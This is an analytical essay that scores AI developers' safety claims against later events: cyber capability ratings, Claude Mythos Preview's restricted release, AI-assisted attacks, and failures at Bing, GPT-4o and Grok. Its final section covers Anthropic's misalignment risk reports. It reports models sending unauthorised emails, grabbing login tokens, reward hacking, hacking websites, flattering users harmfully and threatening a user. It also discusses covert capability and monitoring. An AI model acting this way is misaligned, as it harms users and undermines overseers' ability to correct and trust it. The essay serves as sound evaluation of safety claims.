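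OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium ratings when it revised its framework in April 2025. The revised framework rates a model High if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. A model is Critical if it can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical, it said it would still release the model widely but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

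In December 2025, OpenAI rated its models as "not yet" High. A newer model reached High about seven weeks later, and another reached Critical seven months after that. Neither step counts against the earlier rating, since both involved newer models, and OpenAI had anticipated the first. It tests models on hacking puzzles that require breaking into a practice system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 solved 27% of them in August 2025, and a successor solved 76% in November. In December, OpenAI wrote that it was planning as though each new model could reach High.

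Anthropic has made no comparable threshold claims. Its framework has no threshold for hacking, and the August 2026 risk report does not rate it, although ai.rud.is argues that hacking led to more of the changes in that report than any other subject. Anthropic's most important judgement about hacking was its decision not to sell a model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. According to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Anthropic thought the model was good enough at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare. The partners, which included Amazon Web Services, were to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers did, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million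 in free use (Quartz, 2026). Automated classifiers watched for misuse but did not block the partners' requests, according to hugobowne's notes on the system card in *Project Glasswing*. The card was 244 pages long, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that it was Anthropic's first for a model it wasn't selling.

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Outsiders couldn't check most of the reported flaws, because software makers had not yet fixed them and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic asked human experts to review 198 of the model's reports, and in 89% of cases they gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model. This is decent evidence, but the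 total is still extrapolated from a sample that Anthropic chose.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, confirmed that Mythos Preview was a large step up. It solved 73% of the institute's expert-level puzzles. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no defenders, so the test doesn't show whether the model could successfully attack a well-defended company.

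The security company AISLE was less impressed. It showed several of the flaws that Anthropic had advertised to small, cheap models, some of them free to download, and these recognised many of the same problems. This suggests that Anthropic's lead in analysing code was smaller than its announcement implied. But AISLE had already picked out the relevant piece of code, so its experiment is much weaker evidence about the harder job of searching millions of lines.

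Anthropic correctly predicted that "it will not be long" before other models had such abilities. In late April, the UK institute tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had just released to the public, and found that it did about as well as Mythos Preview. It completed the 32-step attack in two of ten attempts, though OpenAI's safeguards limited what ordinary customers could do with that skill. By July, Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5, which is the same model as its newer Claude Mythos 5 but with stricter filters, while Mythos 5 remained available by invitation only. In August, one blogger, writing at ai.rud.is, judged that GLM-5.3, a freely available Chinese model, was as capable as Mythos 5. If he is right, the restrictions gave defenders about four months to prepare.

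In April, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic got around the restrictions by exploiting a flaw in a data collection platform and obtaining a key to several models, including Mythos Preview. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had taken the model itself.

### Was it GPT-2 again?

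People immediately compared Mythos to GPT-2, including in a Reddit thread, described by InfoQ (2026), that asked whether the talk about Mythos was hype or marketing. In both cases, outsiders could not rule out a publicity stunt.

Anthropic had much better evidence of danger than OpenAI had when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had only imagined the misuse, whereas Mythos Preview had already produced working attacks on real software, and the makers of that software could confirm the flaws. Anthropic's precaution also gave its partners time to repair flaws, but defenders had little to repair while OpenAI withheld GPT-2.

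A head start helps only to the extent that defenders use it. If partners find and fix a share f of the flaws that attackers would otherwise have found, and a share u of the affected computers install the fixes in time, then 1 − f × u of the danger remains. If f is 50% and u is 60%, 70% of the danger remains. The 30% reduction is still worth a few months' delay, so a restricted release can be sensible even if it doesn't prevent most of the damage. Nobody has published estimates of f or u for Project Glasswing.

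### Attacks and warnings before October 2026

By the time Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it had been reporting AI-assisted attacks for eight months. It warned in August 2025 that AI was enabling cybercrime, as The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* noted. In one case, a criminal had used Claude in a campaign of theft and extortion against at least 17 organisations. In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign by a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state. The hackers had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, though some of the passwords it reported stealing didn't work. Anthropic predicted that less experienced groups would be able to carry out similar attacks.

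The warnings then became more urgent. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In an open letter on 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that they expected many threats against hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they also predicted more attacks, and more complicated ones, in the coming months. The letter followed several breaches involving AI, including one in July in which OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the company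 Hugging Face.

This is an unusually good forecast to score, because it has a rough date and nobody had to wait long.

### The PHP flaws

On 21 October 2026 the makers of PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found in audits using AI models. Many people expected a disaster. Attackers had made their first attempts on 17 October, four days before the fixes, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, and far more followed once the fixes were out. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts and Japanese banks had gone offline. But German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no attempt that had succeeded, Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported. (The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity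 agency.)

On 26 October there was still no known mass exploitation. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that researchers' decoy servers had received more than 50,000 malicious requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attacks on his own decoys, which he had deliberately made easy to attack. The security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its statement linking an attack on a European government agency to the flaws.

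Three days later, Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks and that another firm, Dream, had found 24 compromised firewalls. Most of Dream's cases dated from 23 and 24 October, before the reassuring statements. Dream attributed the break-ins to a Chinese group that had started with about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed its list to 240 and broken into a tenth of those. On 22 of the 24, the intruders only left themselves a way back in. They concentrated on the other two, which belonged to a network affiliated with the US government.

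It is too early to say that the flaws did little harm. A careful group that attacks 24 machines out of 19,000 would hardly affect a count of mass attacks, and the damage from hidden access may come much later. But the fear of an immediate, indiscriminate wave of break-ins was too pessimistic, and by December Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

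Fast patching explains only part of this. Arghire noted that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. These servers come closest to showing what would have happened without the fixes, and attackers had a strong reason to target them. The main obstacle seems to have been that attackers had to adapt an attack to each target. It also helped that the security company Trail of Bits kept private an attack it had built, which its chief executive said worked against ordinary server set-ups.

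The episode does little to discredit the AI developers, because most of the alarm about PHP came from the security industry and the press. It supports the developers on the narrower question of capability, since AI models had helped find serious flaws in some of the world's most widely used software.

### The autumn surge

The more damaging attacks that autumn did not rely on newly discovered flaws. In the summer, a Chinese engineer had released Artex, an AI tool for defending computers, and hackers adapted it for attack. It automates steps that people used to carry out and typically targets known flaws that the victim has not fixed. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reported that US officials had linked the tool to breaches of systems used by the two agencies, though it was not clear how significant those breaches were.

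On 30 November the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, disclosed that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving Artex and similar tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. It would not say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). Canadian officials had handled cases in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in under three hours.

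A Reuters survey of 16 security companies gives the best indication of the total. The companies reported 30% to 100% more breaches than a year earlier, and some were turning victims away. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Claims Journal, 2026) recounts that Guy Segal of the Israeli firm Sygnia realised his company had reached its limit when a client in Asia reported a breach on 29 October. But the sample is small, the companies profit from demand for protection, and they can count breaches much more easily than they can tell which ones AI caused. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) notes that not everyone in the industry agreed about the strain.

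The evidence supports the August letter on the number of attacks but not, so far, on their complexity. CISA found that the tools let hackers work faster and against more targets without changing their tactics. Joe Lin, who runs a company that sells offensive hacking services, said that attackers who use Artex give up stealth and depth for speed. The evidence also only partly supports Anthropic's prediction about less experienced groups. The FBI warned that Artex lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks, but the users Microsoft has named include Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-aligned group that was already among the most capable in the world.

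### The Binance theft

In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, a theft the FBI blamed on North Korea. Binance's investigators described months of preparation, including fake job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was Binance's own and the only new element, since the other steps needed no AI.

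If Segal is right, the theft is weak evidence about whether models make hackers more capable, which is what developers had been forecasting. It is better evidence of a different danger, that a company's own AI tools give thieves something new to take over. The loss is large enough to dominate any list of AI-related damage, so whether it is counted matters. A fair count would include it as a theft in which AI played a part, but not as evidence that AI gave North Korea skills it lacked.

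### Weaknesses in encryption

The latest warnings concern cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, describes two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The other improved on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

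Anyone can check the HAWK result by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the secret keys, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explained on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026). The AES result is harder to check because it speeds up an attack that remains impractical. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem states the right thing.

Later in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about further weaknesses. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They saw no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, but the companies did not announce a pause in the statement.

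The companies' behaviour implies a forecast that these weaknesses could do serious harm in the wrong hands. It is too early to judge that forecast, because experts have no public result to examine, and secrecy may prevent the predicted harm. The companies' reassurance that there is no immediate threat can be tested sooner, since a successful attack on a system in use would count against it. In July, Green thought the timing was fortunate (quoted in Willison, 2026), because the world is already replacing its older encryption with new schemes and this is a good moment to discover which of them are weak.

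### Capability and damage

| Claim | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2023: GPT-4 is no better than existing tools at exploiting flaws and worse at finding new ones | Exploited 13 of 15 known flaws in 2024, but only one without a description | Optimistic error for known flaws; borne out for new ones |
| OpenAI, December 2025: any new model could reach High | OpenAI treated a model as High seven weeks after its last "not yet" | Borne out, by OpenAI's own rating |
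| Anthropic, April 2026: Mythos Preview is exceptionally good at hacking, and others will soon match it | UK government tests; GPT-5.5 within weeks | Borne out |
| Anthropic, April 2026: the model is too risky for general release | Partners had time to fix flaws, and rivals caught up | Cannot be scored |
| Open letter, August 2026: more attacks, and more complicated ones, within months | Sharp rise in reported breaches; tactics largely unchanged | Borne out for number; cannot yet be scored for complexity |
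| OpenAI and Anthropic, December 2026: the cryptographic findings are dangerous but no immediate threat | None yet | Cannot be scored |

The restriction on Mythos Preview can't explain why known attacks have not done more damage. Artex has no AI model of its own and relies on outside ones, and Dream found that the suspected Chinese group it investigated had used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi and installed Anthropic's Claude Code. Hackers did not need the most capable model to exploit flaws that their victims had left open for months. The restriction may have prevented attacks that used new flaws in well-maintained software. The best evidence of this would be a list of the flaws that Glasswing partners fixed, showing which ones attackers later tried to exploit on computers that had not been updated.

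## Did products declared safe for release prove safe?

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it judged the model too risky to sell. More often, developers run their checks, conclude that a product is ready and release it to millions of people. Releasing a product amounts to claiming it is safe, even when the announcement barely mentions safety, and the public starts testing that claim the same day.

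### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, at first for a limited group of users. The chatbot ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and Microsoft said in its announcement that the two companies had built in safeguards against harmful content. Within ten days the chatbot had insisted to one user that the year was 2022 and threatened a student who had published its hidden instructions. It had also told Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

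Users and journalists found these problems, often by talking to the chatbot for longer than Microsoft had expected. A week after the launch, Microsoft wrote that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or draw it into a tone the company hadn't intended. It also admitted that it had not fully foreseen people chatting with a search engine for entertainment. It soon capped conversations at five questions.

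Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That is hard to accept, because Roose needed only two hours and some questions unrelated to search, and any tester could have done the same. In November 2022 a user of an early test version had complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot, which Microsoft internally called Sydney, was rude. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing the model into Bing without more training.

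The chatbot is not known to have hurt anyone, but its release still counts as a small optimistic error because the safeguards failed in ordinary use. User ratings gave little sign of these failures. Microsoft reported the same week that 71% of ratings for the AI's answers were positive.

### What OpenAI knew about GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its system card in August. One section of the card covers emotional reliance, meaning that people may become attached to a chatbot that sounds human. In early tests, OpenAI had noticed users writing as if they had a bond with the model, for example "This is our last day together." OpenAI wrote that these cases seemed benign but that the effects over longer periods needed study.

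In March 2025, OpenAI published research with the MIT Media Lab that included a four-week trial of ChatGPT use with nearly 1,000 people. Heavier users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. Participants chose how much to use it, so the trial couldn't show whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used it more.

A month later OpenAI updated GPT-4o, in a rollout that began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the model praised whatever they wrote. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a test reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On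 Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

"We fell short," the company wrote in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, which put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. (Sycophancy is the field's word for telling users what they want to hear.)

### How a known risk reached the public

A few days later, OpenAI published a much more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, a set of reward signals scores the model's answers, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreement, and OpenAI believes the new signal, along with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

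OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update based on the user trial and later described this as "the wrong call".

The user trial was a poor reason to overrule the testers, because flattery makes people like a model more. Suppose, using invented figures, that there was initially a 10% chance that the update was harmfully flattering, and that testers would feel uneasy about 60% of flattering updates and 20% of harmless ones. Their unease should then have raised the chance to 25%. If users like 90% of flattering updates and 70% of the others, a good user trial should have raised it again, to 30%. Whatever the exact figures, good ratings aren't evidence against flattery if people enjoy being flattered.

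OpenAI had also recognised the risk outside its release process. Its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the problem in GPT-4o for a while. Researchers were working on emotional reliance, but OpenAI admits that their work was not yet part of the release checks. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with the model's answers to questions about suicide and health. No release test measured sycophancy. Hands-on testers weren't told to look for it, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

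A company can name a risk in a system card, fund research on it and still release a product with that problem because nobody has turned the research into a test with a pass mark. OpenAI staff expected the April update to be subtle, so they did not announce it in advance. Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics looked good.

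### The lawsuits and the 0.15%

The safety of other versions of GPT-4o remained in question after OpenAI withdrew the update. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update came out. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him over months of conversation and that the company's own systems had flagged hundreds of his messages about self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its protections.

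On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. Two and a half years earlier, Microsoft had found much the same problem in Bing, which used an OpenAI model.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. It estimated that the same percentage showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That estimate and the reaction when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 both fit the 2024 warning about reliance. So many users objected to the change that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days.

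The 1.2 million figure counts people who bring suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, not people it has harmed. About one American adult in twenty has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so many of these users would have had them anyway, and some may have got help from the chatbot. But the figure shows how important the model's answers are. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI judged that the August version of GPT-5 answered as intended 77% of the time, and an updated version 91%.

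Seven more people or families sued OpenAI in November 2025, four of them over suicides. They alleged that the company had compressed months of safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to launch before Google. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's death (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several plaintiffs, announced three further suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

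Eight American states filed their own suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They argue that the harms were foreseeable and that the company misled people into believing ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune notes that all the states' allegations may date from before then. But the watchdog group Common Sense Media has found that some of the new protections don't work as intended. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports dozens of private suits, as well as earlier ones by Florida and British Columbia.

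The complaints give one side's account, and plaintiffs' lawyers choose the worst conversations. Few of these cases have reached a ruling on what caused a death. OpenAI has admitted that it was too optimistic about the April update. Whether GPT-4o as a whole caused deaths is still in dispute, but OpenAI's admission about long conversations is already evidence against any claim that its safeguards were reliable.

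### Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok, a chatbot that replies publicly to users of the social network X. In May 2025 Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. It promised to publish its prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

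Less than eight weeks later, Musk announced that his team had "improved" Grok "significantly". On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Users spread the posts widely before xAI removed them. The company apologised on 12 July and explained that an update had activated old instructions. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it had copied extremist users. The faulty code was live for 16 hours, and xAI said the underlying model was not to blame.

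Sixteen hours is a long time for a company that had promised round-the-clock monitoring, so that promise counts as an optimistic error. The promise about review is harder to score, because xAI did not make clear whether anyone had reviewed the July change. There was no other safety claim to score. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI for launching its next model, Grok 4, on 9 July without a system card. xAI published one in August.

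At the end of December 2025, users discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and sometimes of children, to put them in bikinis or sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. xAI limited the feature to paying customers and then, in mid-January, said it had blocked such edits of real people. xAI could have foreseen this risk before release, since people had been making fake nude images with AI for years and the company already sold a "spicy" setting for its image generator. It seems more likely that xAI chose to release the feature with few limits than that it failed to foresee the risk.

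### Eleven months without the filters

Users discovered the problems with Bing, GPT-4o and Grok because they could see them on their screens. A missing safeguard can go unnoticed for much longer. The biological filters that Anthropic switched on in May 2025 did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test its models. The gap lasted until April 2026 and covered about 50,000 people.

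According to Constantin, a software setting meant only for internal use turned off both the filters and their logging. A dangerous request would therefore have left no alert to review. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic wrote that many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker it plans for. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

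Anthropic then had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written in the old conversations for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

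The review is good evidence that misuse was not widespread, but weaker evidence that no careful person misused the models. Anthropic says that an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's questions would have been among the 378 red-teaming transcripts, of which staff read only 30. If one of those transcripts came from an attacker, the chance that staff read it was at most 8%, and even then it would have looked like part of the job.

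The argument from short conversations has a similar weakness. The contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, so someone could have spread a project over many short chats. Mowshowitz also argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that a single exchange could matter if the attacker lacks only one piece of knowledge.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low". It later raised the rating to "low", although it had found no harm. The change makes sense because the rating described how well protected the models were, and a protection the company relied on had been missing. The February rating was therefore wrong even if no harm resulted. The February report had also not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

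The discovery also made Anthropic less confident in its other safeguards, and it wrote that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The main reason to agree is how long the gap lasted. A company that opens one such gap a year and takes a month to notice it has an average of 0.08 undetected gaps at any moment (one a year times a twelfth of a year). If it takes eleven months, the average is 0.92. Mowshowitz agreed that the likelihood of other such mistakes was the right thing to worry about, and also objected to how long they often last and how much traffic they affect. The contractors who used Mythos Preview without permission in April also used it without the biological filters.

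Anthropic's independent trust, which helps oversee the company, could have required an outside review of the August report but did not. Readers therefore have only the company's word that its search was thorough.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law and can demand records that outsiders lack, began investigating AI companies in summer 2026. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that they cover safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The immediate cause was a series of incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Curi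 (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

The FTC has asked about such claims before. *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms*, a note by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit on an earlier investigation of OpenAI, lists requests for every public statement about the capabilities and risks of the company's products. According to Lennett's *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (2025), in September 2025 the agency asked seven companies, including OpenAI and xAI, how they evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions. That inquiry was a general study with no enforcement case attached, whereas the 2026 demands can lead to litigation.

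The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, and a company needs to have a reasonable basis when it makes a factual claim. OpenAI's boast about GPT-6 Astra's intelligence and alignment is probably too vague to break this rule, but a statement that filters monitor certain conversations is specific enough. The rule doesn't require intent, so a finding of deception would show that a claim was misleading or poorly supported, but not that the company lied. The internal documents could show more, such as who had doubts before a release and what happened to them.

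The FTC inquiry had produced no public finding by early December, and there are reasons to be cautious about whatever it concludes. The agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's task force on advanced AI. Anthropic has warned investors that it expects disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the FTC's early focus on the company seemed to confirm this. FTC cases often end in settlements in which the company admits nothing.

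| Claim | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2023: Bing's chatbot has safeguards against harmful content | Threats and declarations of love in long chats | Optimistic error, with little known harm |
| OpenAI, August 2024: emotional reliance on GPT-4o needs study | Signs of strong attachment in about 0.15% of weekly users | Borne out |
| OpenAI, April 2025: the GPT-4o update is ready | Withdrawn within days; "the wrong call" | Optimistic error |
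| xAI, May 2025: review and constant monitoring of Grok | Extremist posts over 16 hours in July | Optimistic error for monitoring; cannot be scored for review |
| Anthropic, February 2026: very low risk from known biological and chemical weapons | Filters off for about 50,000 contractors; rating changed to "low" | Optimistic error, by Anthropic's own revision |
| OpenAI and Anthropic: public claims about safeguards | FTC inquiry and state lawsuits under way | Cannot yet be scored |

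### The releases nobody heard about

This table can't show how often developers are wrong about releases, because it includes only cases that went wrong or came under suspicion. Calculating an error rate requires the total number of releases, and nobody keeps an agreed count.

In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year. If the April update was one of them, the company withdrew one in five. With so few cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from under 1% to just over 70%. The other four are not clearly successes either, because a release can look trouble-free for months and then become the subject of a lawsuit, as happened with the versions Adam Raine used, which OpenAI never withdrew.

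It is also unclear what counts as a release. The GPT-4o failure came from an unannounced update, Grok's failures came from a change in instructions and then a new image feature, and Anthropic's gap came from a software setting. Counting only new models with system cards would miss all of these, although developers probably make such changes far more often than they launch models. Counting every change would produce a much lower error rate, mostly because nobody would have examined the small ones.

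The number of incidents also depends on how heavily a product is used. ChatGPT handled about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. At that scale, a fault that appears once in ten million messages would occur about 250 times a day, while in an equally safe product with a thousandth of the traffic it would occur about once every four days. A fair comparison would have to count serious failures per conversation, and only the developers know how many conversations there are.

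Incident lists mostly collect what users, journalists or the companies have reported. Suppose two developers each make 50 releases. Ten of the first developer's releases go wrong, and it discloses eight of the failures. Twenty of the second developer's go wrong, but outsiders learn of only four. The second developer would look twice as safe despite failing twice as often. Anthropic said it had published its safeguard gap partly so that other developers would check for the same mistake. By mid-August, according to Constantin, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

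## How have claims of low risk from misbehaving models held up?

Anthropic's biological filters guard against people who want to misuse a model. A model can also do harm that nobody asked for, because training gave it bad goals or because it ignores its instructions in order to finish a task. Researchers call this misalignment. Since October 2025, Anthropic has argued in a series of documents that misalignment in its models is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In 2026, some of those models attacked real computer systems during tests, which gave outsiders a good chance to check Anthropic's reasoning.

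### From "very low" to "low"

The first document, by Bowman and colleagues, covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It examined nine ways a model could cause disaster, including poisoning the training data of its successors and skewing decisions inside a major government. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the document's three general reasons for considering the risk low: Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

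Anthropic then updated the rating three times.

| Date | Models | Risk of catastrophe from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Mainly Mythos 5 and Model 2, which Anthropic has not released | "low" |

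By February, Anthropic already knew of some misbehaviour. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's admission that Opus 4.6 had, in rare cases, sent unauthorised emails to complete a task, and had aggressively acquired login tokens.

Anthropic was more worried in its April update than the rating suggests. It disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think they made Mythos Preview dangerous, but it wrote that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". In one version of the update, Anthropic says it believes it has an achievable path to keeping risks low, while in another it claims a path only to "significant improvement" on the failures it had already found in Mythos Preview.

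Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes some errors in training. In February the company threw away three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing the work. It also accidentally trained some models on their written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because doing so makes that reasoning a less trustworthy record. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty during that time.

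### The argument for "low"

In August Anthropic built its case from eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.
2. The expected harm from the misalignment Anthropic already knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about, and that affects the model's behaviour generally, is very unlikely.
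4. The expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
5. If known or context-dependent misalignment began to lead to a catastrophe, Anthropic's precautions would be likely to prevent it.
6. If the misalignment were unknown and general, the precautions would be somewhat likely to prevent it.
7. Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong.
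8. The risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

In simplified form, the risk from each kind of misalignment is the chance that the model has the problem, times the chance that precautions fail to stop it, times the chance that an unstopped problem ends in catastrophe. With invented figures of 3%, 40% and 5%, the risk is 0.06%. Each estimate can be wrong by a lot while the product still looks small, so the final rating is a poor guide to whether the reasoning is sound.

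Anthropic listed four limitations. The models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, they might recognise tests more often than it thinks, and they might have context-dependent problems that are harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The incidents that summer are most relevant to the last limitation.

### METR's reviews

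METR has reviewed the argument three times and each time accepted the conclusion while doubting part of the reasoning.

For the October 2025 review, METR read the unredacted report, questioned key employees and received other non-public evidence. It agreed with Anthropic on all nine routes to disaster, but only "mostly" agreed on two of the three general reasons. It thought Anthropic had been too vague about which tasks were complex enough to make Opus 4 reveal its reasoning, and so might be overconfident about monitoring. Opus 4 could also, in theory, have bad tendencies that the tests didn't make obvious, though METR thought this unlikely. METR's confidence in the conclusion fell only slightly.

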